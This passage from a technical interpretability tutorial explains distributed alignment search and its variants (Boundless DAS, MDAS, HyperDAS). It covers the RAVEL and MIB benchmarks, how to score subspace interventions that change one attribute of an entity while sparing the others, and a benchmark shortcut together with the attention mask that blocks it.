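Suppose one training step uses the prompts "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris" in Llama 3 8B, with a 128-dimensional subspace. At, say, layer 15, we replace the subspace's contents at "nna" with those from "Paris", then run the remaining layers. The subspace is still random and small, so the model will probably still predict "Austria". If "France" gets a probability of 0.02, the loss is $-\ln 0.02 = 3.9$. Backpropagation then computes how the loss would change with each of the $128 \times 4{,}096 = 524{,}288$ entries of $R$. The optimiser tilts the subspace slightly to make "France" more likely, and the next batch contains other cities. Once the probability of "France" reaches 0.9, the loss for this pair is about 0.1.

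The gradient shows what kind of direction the search favours. Take a subspace with a single direction $r$, write $\delta$ for $h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered activation. Ignoring the constraint that $r$ has length one,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = (r \cdot \delta)\, g + (r \cdot g)\, \delta$$

Gradient descent therefore pulls $r$ towards both the difference between the prompts, $\delta$, and the change that would make the later layers produce the label, $-g$. Class means use only the difference between prompts. The loss does not require $\delta$ and $-g$ to belong to the same feature of the model.

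### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the correct output is "true" if $(a = b)$ and $(c = d)$ are both true or both false. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are "true", and A, B, C, C is "false". The researchers represented each object as a random vector of four numbers and trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons until it solved the task perfectly on objects that were not in its training data.

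The natural hypothesis is that the network works out both equalities and then compares them. A base input of A, A, B, C has an equal left pair and an unequal right pair, so the output is "false". If the source input starts with D, E, swapping in its left equality makes both pairs count as unequal, and the output should change to "true". Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 training examples of this sort for each hypothesis. They compared the full hypothesis with two others that would also solve the task, one that stores only the left equality and one that stores only the identity of the first object:

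| What the network supposedly stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These are IIAs for subspaces with eight dimensions per variable, and guessing gives about 0.5. The drop after layer 1 suggests that the network has combined the two equalities by then. A search over groups of adjacent neurons found no IIA above 0.60, so looking only at individual neurons would have missed the result. Trying every group of neurons quickly becomes impractical as layers get wider. Geiger and colleagues also tested a version with 32 neurons per layer, which has about 600 million possible groups of 16 in each layer.

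The perfect score is the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. The two eight-dimensional subspaces also fill the whole layer, so the search only had to divide the layer between them. The score of 0.97 with two dimensions per variable is more impressive.

Geiger and colleagues also checked what the subspaces contained by running a second search inside them. They searched the left-equality subspace for the identity of the first object and got 0.51, so the network had stored the relation without the objects. The result was different for BERT, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word ("taxi" against "car"). A subspace for "the first word implies the second" reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9, but the second search recovered the first word's identity from it at 0.98. So despite its perfect IIA,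 the subspace held a record of both words rather than the relation between them, which later layers could work out from that record.

### How many dimensions to learn

The researcher must choose the size of the subspace before training. One dimension is the strictest choice and suits concepts with two values. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned single directions for grammatical distinctions such as singular against plural, so that a swap should change the model's prediction after "The man near the cabinet" from "is" to "are". A single direction has few parameters to fit, and 100 training steps of four pairs each were enough. Directions learned in one language also worked in others, and worked better between languages with similar syntax, which suggests they were not merely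 overfitted to their training sentences.

An attribute with many values, such as country, usually needs more dimensions, and even the two-valued equalities above improved from 0.88 with one dimension to 0.97 with two. But part of the gain from a larger subspace doesn't show that it captures the attribute better, because swapping more dimensions copies more of the source's activation and so comes closer to replacing all of it.

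Trying every size is slow, since each requires its own training run. Wu and colleagues therefore made the size itself learnable, in a version called Boundless DAS. It trains a full rotation of the activation space, in which $R$ has as many rows as columns, and gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

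Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the boundaries of the block of coordinates that stands for the concept. The upper boundary is learned together with the rotation. The swap then mixes the two activations coordinate by coordinate:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big((1-m)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The temperature $\beta$ falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. With boundaries at 0 and 128, coordinate 100 at first takes 56 percent of its value from the source and coordinate 150 takes 37 percent, so the gradient can tell whether moving the boundary would help. By the end, the shares are 100 and 0 percent, and the result is an ordinary subspace.

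In successful runs on the price task, the score stayed stable while the subspace for each variable shrank to between 5 and 10 percent of the dimensions. A hypothesis with only the lower bound reached the best IIA, 0.90. Two hypotheses that Wu and colleagues considered wrong, including one in which the model compares the price with the midpoint of the interval, reached 0.70 and 0.72, against a baseline of about 0.60. Letting the subspace size vary requires a full rotation matrix, which has 16.8 million entries in a model with 4,096 dimensions, 32 times as many as a fixed 128-dimensional subspace needs.

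Desiderata-based component masking goes the other way and learns very little. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied it to Llama 3 70B, which read short stories about what two characters knew. They recorded activations for 500 prompts and computed their singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the activations they account for, much like principal components. The search then only decides which of these directions to swap. Each gets a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

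$$L = -\,\text{logit}(y) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\text{logit}(y)$ is the model's raw score for the predicted answer, and a larger $\lambda$ yields a smaller subspace. At the end, every mask value is rounded to 0 or 1.

Prakash and colleagues had at most 500 numbers to learn, so they needed only 80 training pairs, plus 80 for validation. The method can only choose among directions that appear in the recorded activations, which makes it less prone to overfitting than a freely learned rotation. But if the concept doesn't line up with the singular vectors, the mask has to include several of them, along with any other information they carry.

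### Labels or output distributions

The DAS loss depends only on the probability of one label. If the label is "the U.S.", a swap that makes the model say "America" incurs a high loss even though the country is right. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) introduces Concept DAS, which compares whole output distributions instead. Its loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's output distribution on the base prompt after the swap differs from its distribution on the source prompt without any intervention. Training therefore favors a subspace whose swap reproduces the model's normal output on the source prompt, including how it divides probability among synonyms.

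This works only if the model would give the predicted answer on the source prompt. For the country example, the source would have to be "Paris is in", because the model is unlikely to continue "I love Paris" with a country. For variables inside a computation, there may be no suitable source. Suppose the base prompt is a multiple-choice question with options A to D, where C is correct, and the source has options E to H, where F is correct. If we swap only the position of the correct answer, the model should output "B", the second option of the base prompt. But "B" is not an option in the source prompt and gets almost no probability there, so the source prompt's output can't serve as the target.

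Bao compared the methods on MIB, using the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. The multiple-choice columns come from school science questions, and the carry column from two-digit addition. Each cell gives the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What the search learns or swaps | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) |
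| Concept DAS | 93 (97) | 42 (61) | 27 (31) |
| mask over raw entries | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) |
| mask over principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 32 (44) |
| mask over SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) |
| the whole activation | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 29 (35) |

Concept DAS does well on the answer letter, which is the output itself, but on the answer's position it is no better on average than replacing the whole activation. DAS is clearly best on the answer's position, the variable that most needs separating from others. None of the methods does well on the carry in this model, though DAS reached 65 percent in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Bao now calls Concept DAS a method for steering a model, after reviewers of an earlier version questioned whether it locates variables. DAS has remained the usual starting point for locating variables, and both methods that *Findings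 of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes for doing so extend it.

### The sweep over layers and tokens

All these searches require choosing a layer and a token position first. For a city's attributes, researchers usually use the last token of the name. Each activation in a language model depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at "nna" is the first that can depend on the whole word "Vienna". Using the last token also gives a comparable position for names that split into different numbers of tokens. This is a reasonable default, but the model might not compute the country until a later token, such as "in".

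The layer matters just as much, because the same position can carry different variables at different depths. Prakash and colleagues used stories in which one character fills a container with beer and another fills one with coffee. They replaced the activation at the prompt's final token with the one from a story that had other drinks and the characters in reverse order. In layers 34 to 52, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", so the activation encoded which of the two drinks to fetch. From layer 56 on, the answer changed to "tea", the other story's answer, so by then the activation held the drink itself.

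The standard remedy is a sweep, in which researchers train a separate subspace at every candidate site. Wu and colleagues did this for seven layers and every token from the first digit of the price onwards. The boundary variables appeared most clearly in layer 10, at one token shortly after the price. Scores dropped at the next few tokens and rose again at the last token of the prompt. A researcher who had tested only one of the tokens in between could have concluded that the model doesn't store these variables.

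Each of those searches took about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics processor, and the whole set of experiments took roughly two weeks on 16 of them. A prompt of ten tokens in a model with 32 layers has 320 sites, or 3,200 if the source token can vary independently of the base token. There are several ways to economise:

- Boguraev and colleagues could afford every layer and every position in their sentence templates because each search was so short.
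- Mueller and colleagues tried only a few hand-picked tokens, such as the letter of the correct choice and the end of the prompt.
- Trinley and colleagues trained at every second layer. For models with 32 to 72 billion parameters even that was too expensive, so they chose layers by replacing whole activations on 200 examples, which needs no training.

Swapping whole activations is generally a sensible first step, because a site where this doesn't change the answer is a poor place to look for a subspace. Some newer methods train a second network to select the site automatically.

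### Why the winner needs a fresh test set

A sweep produces hundreds of scores, and the highest one is likely to be partly luck. Suppose none of 192 sites (32 layers times six token positions) carries the concept, and each swap succeeds half the time by chance. With 100 pairs, each site's score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will average about 64 percent, but the same site would average only 50 percent on new pairs. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller, but choosing among seeds and subspace sizes adds to it.

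The remedy is to learn $R$ on one set of pairs, choose the site, size and seed on a second, and measure the final IIA once on a third. Mueller and colleagues provide a training set, a validation set and two test sets, one public and one private. In one task, the private set also contains names and objects that are not in the public training or test data. The equivalent for countries is to hold out cities as well as pairs, for the same reason as with a probe.

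Studies often choose a layer using the same data they use to score it. Trinley and colleagues did this in their layer search, picking the best layer for each mechanism, though they then trained and tested at the chosen layers with other data. Boguraev and colleagues used 100 held-out pairs but took the highest score across layers on those same pairs. This affects their comparison between languages less than their absolute scores, because they took the same maximum for the control conditions.

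The benchmark convention of reporting the average over layers alongside the best layer helps for another reason. In the table above, replacing the whole activation has the highest best-layer score for the answer letter, 100, because some layer already holds the finished answer. Its average of 63 shows that it does much worse across layers. The average still involves some selection, because the protocol takes the best token at each layer before averaging, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains. That paper also reports that training a subspace three times at one site gave a spread of only 0.9 points either way, so the random seed mattered little at that site.

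*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports an unsuccessful search that used separate sets for training, selection and testing. Dalton looked for the carry in four-digit sums in two versions of Olmo-3 7B, one from early and one from late in the model's post-training. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, used another 256 to choose among four layers, two positions and three seeds, and kept 64 for the final test. On those 64, the swap produced the predicted answer once in the early version and eight times in the late one, an IIA of 1.6 and 12.5 percent. Both learned regions filled about half of the residual stream, whereas in Wu and colleagues' unsuccessful runs the region had shrunk to nothing, so a large region does not show that a search has succeeded.

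The low score on fresh pairs rules out the particular subspace that the search found, but the model may still have a carry variable. Probes could read the carry at the end of the prompt with 71 to 74 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common value. The model might spread the carry over several tokens or layers, or store it in a curved form that would need a non-linear alignment map. It might also add without anything that corresponds to a carry. Or 1,024 pairs may simply be too few to train a rotation with 16.8 million entries, since Wu and colleagues used 20,000.

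## Measuring control of one attribute while sparing the others

Swapping a good country subspace and swapping the whole activation both turn "Austria" into "France", so IIA measured only on country prompts doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to repeat the swap on prompts about other attributes and check whether those answers stay the same.

### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this check into a benchmark with five types of entity:

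| Entity type | Attributes | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 |
| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 |
| Physical object | category, colour, size, texture | 563 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 |

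Each type has between 50 and 150 prompt templates. Some are used to elicit an attribute, with either a sentence ("Paris is in the continent of") or a fragment of structured data for the model to complete. Wikipedia sentences that merely mention an entity can also serve as source prompts.

The benchmark tests generalisation in two ways. The entity split uses half of the cities for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. The context split divides the templates instead and keeps the cities the same. Linear probes generalise much better to new prompts than to new cities. In layer 7 of Llama 2 7B, probes identified a city's country with 100 percent accuracy for known cities in new prompts and 78 percent for new cities. The corresponding accuracies for latitude were 100 and 18 percent.

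Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates that the model handled best. For Llama 2 7B this left 800 cities, about which the model answered 97 percent of prompts correctly. They then defined three scores for a subspace that supposedly carries a target attribute:

- The *cause* score is the share of swaps on prompts about the target after which the model gives the source's value.
- The *isolate* score is the share of swaps on prompts about another attribute after which the model still gives the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes.
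- The *disentangle* score is the average of the two.

### Three swaps scored by hand

Suppose the target is the country and we run 100 swaps for each of the six city attributes. The cells give the number of correct answers in a made-up but plausible case:

| Prompt asks for | Correct answer | Whole activation | No change | Good subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | source's | 80 | 0 | 75 |
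| continent | base's | 25 | 100 | 80 |
| language | base's | 10 | 100 | 85 |
| latitude | base's | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| longitude | base's | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| time zone | base's | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| **Cause** | | 80 | 0 | 75 |
| **Isolate** | | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| **Disentangle** | | 45 | 50 | 82.5 |

The whole-activation swap gets a few of the other attributes right because the two cities sometimes share them, as Vienna and Paris share a continent, but it still scores lower than doing nothing. Even a swap that replaced every attribute perfectly would score only about 50, with a cause score of 100 and an isolate score near 0. The baseline for a disentangle score is therefore 50, and a score of 55 means very little. One version of the search by Sun and colleagues averaged 54.8 even though it changed the target attribute in only 2 to 22 percent of swaps, depending on the entity type.

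The exact floor depends on the prompt pairs. If a share $q$ of the pairs used for the cause score have the same value in both prompts, doing nothing gets those right as well, and scores

$$\frac{q + 1}{2}$$

$q$ is likely to be small with 158 countries in the data, but it can be large with six continents unless the researcher removes such pairs. Mistakes by the unaltered model lower the floor slightly. The safest approach is to run the test with no intervention and report the result.

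*Programmable Semantic Interventions* compares interventions with doing nothing on a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". With no intervention, the model's answer matched the predicted answer in 33.3 percent of swaps of the repeated name's position. It matched in 100 percent of swaps of the name's identity, because changing the identity never changes the predicted answer. On position, DAS reached 79.0 percent, but replacing the whole output of the same attention heads reached 77.2 percent, so nearly all of the gain over doing nothing came from choosing the right heads.

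### Training on both kinds of prompt

Plain DAS isn't trained to spare the other attributes. Its loss on a country prompt depends only on whether the model outputs "France", so including directions that encode the language doesn't raise the loss. It may even lower it, since a city where people speak French is more likely to be in France.

Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds prompts whose answers should not change:

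$$L = L_{\text{cause}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} L_{\text{isolate}}(a)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ attributes other than the target. Each term is the usual DAS loss for swapping the same subspace, and only the label differs. If the source city is Paris and the target is the country, the label for "Vienna is in" is "France", while the label for "People in Vienna speak" remains "German". Including a direction that carries the language raises the loss on the second prompt, so training moves the subspace away from that direction.

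Researchers can choose how much weight to give each of the two kinds of prompt. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which uses MDAS to isolate a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B, samples five prompts about the language for every prompt about one of the other five attributes.

On new cities, plain DAS changed the country in 84 percent of swaps but left the other attributes intact in only 30 percent. MDAS changed the country in 66 percent and left the others intact in 83 percent. Averaged over all six city attributes, MDAS had a lower cause score than plain DAS (57 versus 73), but a much higher isolate score (90 versus 51) and a higher disentangle score (73 versus 62).

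This didn't work for every entity type. For the past tense of verbs absent from training, plain DAS had a cause score of 92 and an isolate score of 12, so it copied almost the whole verb. MDAS had a cause score of 1 and an isolate score of 88, so the subspace it learned did almost nothing. Its average for verbs was 49.5.

### The original comparison of methods

In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama 2 7B. These are the disentangle scores, averaged over the five entity types:

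| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| mask over raw entries | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| mask over raw entries, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe is an erasure method. Its directions, like the principal components and the SAE features, were chosen without any swaps, and none of these three methods clearly beat doing nothing. On new cities, principal components scored low on both cause (42) and isolation (35), while SAE features usually changed too little. With language as the target, for example, the SAE scored 92 on isolation and 5 on cause.

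The SAE had two disadvantages in this comparison. It was small by later standards, with 16,384 features, and a classifier chose which features to swap, whereas DAS and the masks were trained on the swaps. Later studies removed the second disadvantage.

### Sparse autoencoders with a trained mask

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested four public SAEs by training a mask on swaps to select features that carry a city's country but not its continent, and vice versa. With the country as the target, the best SAE had a disentangle score of 73 in layer 1, compared with 71 for a mask over raw entries and 94 for DAS.

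The floor here was probably much higher than 50, so a score of 73 is less impressive than it seems. When the target was the country, the mask over raw entries swapped 89 percent of the entries, and the continent stayed correct in 46 percent of cases. When the target was the continent, the mask swapped only 12 percent of the entries, and the model gave the source's continent in 48 percent of cases. We would expect both results if nearly half of the city pairs shared a continent. In that case, copying every entry would score about 73 when the target was the country, and changing nothing would score about the same when the target was the continent. The best SAE probably did no better than these two baselines.

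The DAS result is far above this level, but the experiment used only 40 cities, and the same cities appeared in training and test pairs. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the subspace would work for new cities.

SAEs also rebuild activations imperfectly, which can change answers even without a swap. GPT-2 kept about 95 percent of its knowledge of the cities when the best SAE in layer 1 rebuilt its activations, but only about half with another SAE. This loss limits the isolate score even before the mask selects any features.

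RAVEL has since become a routine test for new SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included it among eight measures for evaluating more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and detailed features together, scored best at the usual sparsity. Scores were higher when more than 400 features were active at once, compared with the 20 to 200 researchers usually aim for. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse codes have to pack several concepts into one feature.

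Small differences between SAEs are more reliable in the disentangle score than in the cause score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds. The disentangle score stayed close to 0.71, so a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs tested once each would exceed the noise, compared with 0.075 for the cause score. A separate problem appears in *C²R* (2026), where a training penalty reduced two known faults of SAEs, the splitting of one feature into several and the absorption of a general feature into a specific one, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same.

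### The benchmark track for causal variables

The broadest comparison since 2024 is the causal-variable track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Participants submit an invertible map from the activation to new coordinates, a list of the coordinates that represent the variable, and the position where they lie. The organisers then run swaps on test data. The tasks include the multiple-choice questions and addition problems described earlier, as well as the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL. The carry in the addition problems remained hard to find.

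For cities, half of the prompts ask for the target attribute and half for another one, so doing nothing again scores about 50. The table gives the share of correct answers in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| mask over raw entries | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
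| mask over SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| mask over principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS was the best of their methods and that SAE features were generally no better than raw entries. They also see evidence that the three attributes can be separated. This is convincing for the continent, but the margin is small for the country, where DAS averaged only 8 points above the floor and the SAE features were level with it.

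The first row comes from a competition held later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes two extensions of DAS from the same team. The simpler one applies tanh to the coordinates, which squeezes each of them into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network during training and did about equally well on cities. The organisers warn that such flexible maps might find variables that the model doesn't contain, and ask for further controls. The extra network brought no gain on this task, so at least its flexibility doesn't explain the improvement over DAS.

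### Attributes that resist separation

All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating some attributes of cities. Changing the country tended to change the language, and changing the latitude tended to change the longitude. The average isolate score can hide such a pair. A latitude subspace that always changed the longitude but no other attribute would have an isolate score of 80 and could reach a disentangle score of 90. Huang and colleagues therefore also published a grid showing how often a swap aimed at each attribute changes each of the others.

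Country and language may be entangled because the model computes one from the other. If it stores only the country and works out the language later, no subspace can change the country without changing the language. The model could also derive the continent from the country. In that case, moving the country variable from Tokyo into a prompt about Vienna should make the model place Vienna in Asia. The isolate score would count this as an error even though the subspace is the one the model uses for the country, and MDAS would train the search away from it. A low isolate score can therefore mean either that the subspace contains too much or that other attributes depend on it. In GPT-2 small, DAS could change the country and keep the continent, which suggests that this model does not derive the continent from that subspace, at least for the 40 cities tested.

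Inference cannot explain the entanglement of latitude and longitude, since knowing one reveals little about the other. Both answers are numbers in a similar range, so the model may handle them through shared directions. Sun and colleagues also found highly similar subspaces for the two in a different model, Llama 3 8B. This makes it more likely that the entanglement is a property of language models, though both studies used the same benchmark.

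The wording of the answers can also make attributes appear entangled. RAVEL's time zones often have names that begin with the continent, such as "America/Chicago". A swap that changes the continent can therefore change the first word of the time zone, even if the model stores continent and time zone separately.

The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all searched activations at the last token of the entity's name and looked only for linear subspaces or sets of entries. All five would have missed an attribute spread over several tokens. The measured entanglement also depends on the layer. In Llama 2 7B, the isolate score of the MDAS country subspace rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, so a researcher who stopped at layer 8 would have overstated the entanglement.

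A failed search for a separate subspace is evidence about only one model at one site, and only to the extent that the method would have found such a subspace if it existed. For example, the MDAS subspaces that had almost no effect on new verbs came from layer 7 of Llama 2 7B. Sun and colleagues measured a cause score of 74 and an isolate score of 80 for the same method on verbs in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. The model or the layer may account for the difference, but verb attributes clearly aren't inseparable in general.

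## Automatic search for the location, the shortcut it learns, and the mask that blocks it

DAS and MDAS require the researcher to choose the token position, and the usual choice, the last token of the entity's name, does not work for every entity. Sun and colleagues automated this choice with HyperDAS, a neural network that takes a plain-English description of a concept and selects, for each pair of prompts, which tokens to swap and in which subspace. HyperDAS set a new record on RAVEL, but it could have scored well through a shortcut that did not require finding a subspace. Its designers noticed the shortcut and tried to block it.

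### From a description to a swap

HyperDAS is a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another computation, in this case a swap. The model under study stays frozen. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, the procedure has four steps:

1. A transformer with eight blocks encodes a description such as "the country of a city". Each block also attends to the model's activations on the base prompt and the source prompt, at every layer. The result is a single vector $e$.
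2. Using $e$, HyperDAS gives every combination of a base token and a source token a weight between 0 and 1. Each base token also gets a weight for being left alone.
3. A small network turns $e$ into a vector $v$, which determines the subspace.
4. HyperDAS swaps that subspace at the chosen tokens, and the model runs its remaining layers.

If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", a successful search pairs "nna" with "Paris", leaves the other tokens alone, and makes the model answer "France".

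During training, the weights are fractions, because gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice. The new content for base token $b$ is a mixture,

$$\tilde h_b = g_{b,\text{none}}\,h_b + \sum_c g_{b,c}\,h_c$$

where $h_c$ is the activation at source token $c$ and the weights for each base token add up to 1. The mixture then takes the place of $h_{\text{source}}$ in the usual swap formula. Wu and colleagues had used weighted swaps of this kind to choose coordinates, and HyperDAS uses them to choose tokens.

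The subspace comes from a Householder reflection:

$$R = R'H, \qquad H = I - 2\,\frac{v v^\top}{v^\top v}$$

Here $R'$ has 128 orthonormal rows and is the same for every concept. Multiplying by $H$ reflects each row in the hyperplane perpendicular to $v$. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the rows of $R$ stay orthonormal whatever $v$ is. For a small example, let $R'$ have the single row $(1, 0, 0)$ and let $v = (1, -2, 0)$. Then $v^\top v = 5$, and the reflected row is

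$$(1,0,0) - \tfrac{2}{5}\,(1,-2,0) = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0),$$

which is the direction used in the first worked example of a swap.

A single reflection can't change a large subspace much. It leaves every vector perpendicular to $v$ unchanged, and within a 128-dimensional subspace those vectors span at least 127 dimensions. The subspaces for any two attributes therefore share at least 126 dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ for the same attribute cluster more tightly than those for different attributes, and suggest that this may explain how HyperDAS separates attributes. If so, the separation takes place in one or two directions, and most of the 128 dimensions either carry little information or are swapped regardless of the attribute. The choice of tokens may also help separate attributes.

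The vector $v$ depends on both prompts as well as the description, so HyperDAS finds a slightly different country subspace for each pair of prompts. Each swap is linear, but a neural network selects the subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that users of DAS take an alignment map with a low loss as sufficient evidence for their hypothesis. This assumption is harder to defend for HyperDAS than for a single rotation, because a search with more freedom has more ways to reach a low loss.

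### Scores and cost

The table compares HyperDAS with MDAS, which swapped only the last token of each entity's name. Each cell gives the cause score and the isolate score in Llama 3 8B, at the best layer between 10 and 15. The symmetric version adds a constraint on the choice of tokens, explained later in this section.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
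| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| **Average disentangle score** | **76.0** | **84.7** | **76.9** |

Most of the improvement over MDAS comes from verbs and cities, where the disentangle score rose by 19 and 15.5 points, compared with half a point for Nobel laureates. HyperDAS could also change more of the activations than MDAS, since it swapped more than one token in 53 percent of cases.

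The test set had new prompts but no new entities, since the training data contained all of RAVEL's cities and laureates. The linear probes on RAVEL showed that new prompts are a much easier test than new cities. The gap could be larger for a hypernetwork, which can read the city's name in every layer and has enough parameters to memorise facts about particular cities.

Training HyperDAS on the country attribute for one epoch took about 469,000 teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), 2.4 times the 194,000 that MDAS took at a single hand-picked token. Running MDAS on three candidate tokens would therefore take more compute than HyperDAS. HyperDAS needs less memory than MDAS when one network covers all 23 attributes (68 gigabytes against 110), because MDAS adds 4.1 gigabytes per attribute. Neither method automates the choice of layer, so Sun and colleagues had to train HyperDAS separately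 at 16 layers to see where it worked best.

### Passing the isolate test by doing nothing

The shortcut exploits the isolate half of RAVEL. Suppose the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the source prompt is "I love Paris", and the instruction is to find the latitude. Swapping the latitude should not change the country, so the correct answer is still "Austria".

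HyperDAS is supposed to preserve the answer "Austria" by finding a subspace that carries latitude but not country. But it has access to the model's activations on the whole base prompt, which show that the question is about the country, and it can compare that with the attribute in the instruction, latitude. When the two attributes differ, it can put all the weight on leaving the tokens alone, and the model answers "Austria" because nothing has changed. When they match, it can swap any amount of the activation, because a cause example tests only one attribute.

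We can add this to the made-up swaps from the previous section, which are the first three rows here, to see how well it would work.

| Strategy | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| always swap the whole activation | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| never swap | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| always swap a good subspace | 75 | 90 | 82.5 |
| swap the whole activation only if the prompt asks about the target | 80 | 100 | 90 |
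| the same, but misjudging one prompt in ten | 72 | 91 | 81.5 |

The shortcut scores higher than the good subspace, and it still comes within a point of it when the search gets a tenth of the prompts wrong. It works the same way for every attribute, so a researcher would seem to have six well-separated subspaces for the six city attributes when the search had only learned to compare two words.

MDAS trains on the same kinds of example but can't use this shortcut, because it learns one matrix per attribute and applies it to every prompt. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* expresses the isolation requirement as a single bit, which records whether the base prompt asks about the attribute the researcher wants to change. In MDAS and in that paper's own method, the bit affects only the training label. The swap is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1, so a good score on both kinds of prompt has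 to come from the subspace. In HyperDAS without a safeguard, the bit can also influence the swap.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Let $c$ and $i$ be the cause and isolate scores, in percent, when the search always swaps. Suppose the search swaps on a share $p$ of prompts, chosen without regard to which attribute they ask about or which cities they involve. If doing nothing scores 0 on cause and 100 on isolate, then

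$$\text{disentangle} = \frac{pc + pi + 100(1-p)}{2} = 50 + \frac{p\,(c+i-100)}{2}.$$

This is above 50 only if $c + i$ is above 100, that is, only if the swap itself separates the attributes. For the whole activation, $c + i = 90$, so the best strategy is never to swap. A search without access to the question therefore can't make up for a bad subspace by choosing when to swap it.

### The localiser mask

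The safeguard is an attention mask. Sun and colleagues hide every token from the first mention of the attribute to the end of the prompt, which in the Vienna example means hiding "country of". HyperDAS can't attend to the activations at those tokens or select those tokens for a swap. Llama still receives the full prompt and answers the question, so the scoring works as before.

Hiding only the later tokens is enough because no activation in Llama depends on tokens that come after it. For example, two prompts might both begin "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the", with one continuing "country of" and the other "continent of". Their activations are identical up to and including "the". With the rest hidden, HyperDAS gets the same input for both prompts, so given the same source and instruction, it has to make the same swap, even if one prompt is a cause example and the other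 an isolate example.

The argument assumes that the visible words fit any question equally well. The mask would fail, or need changing, in several situations:

- The opening may give the question away. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, one template is "People in San Francisco speak". If the mask hides "speak", the words "People in" remain, and a search could learn that prompts starting this way usually ask about language.
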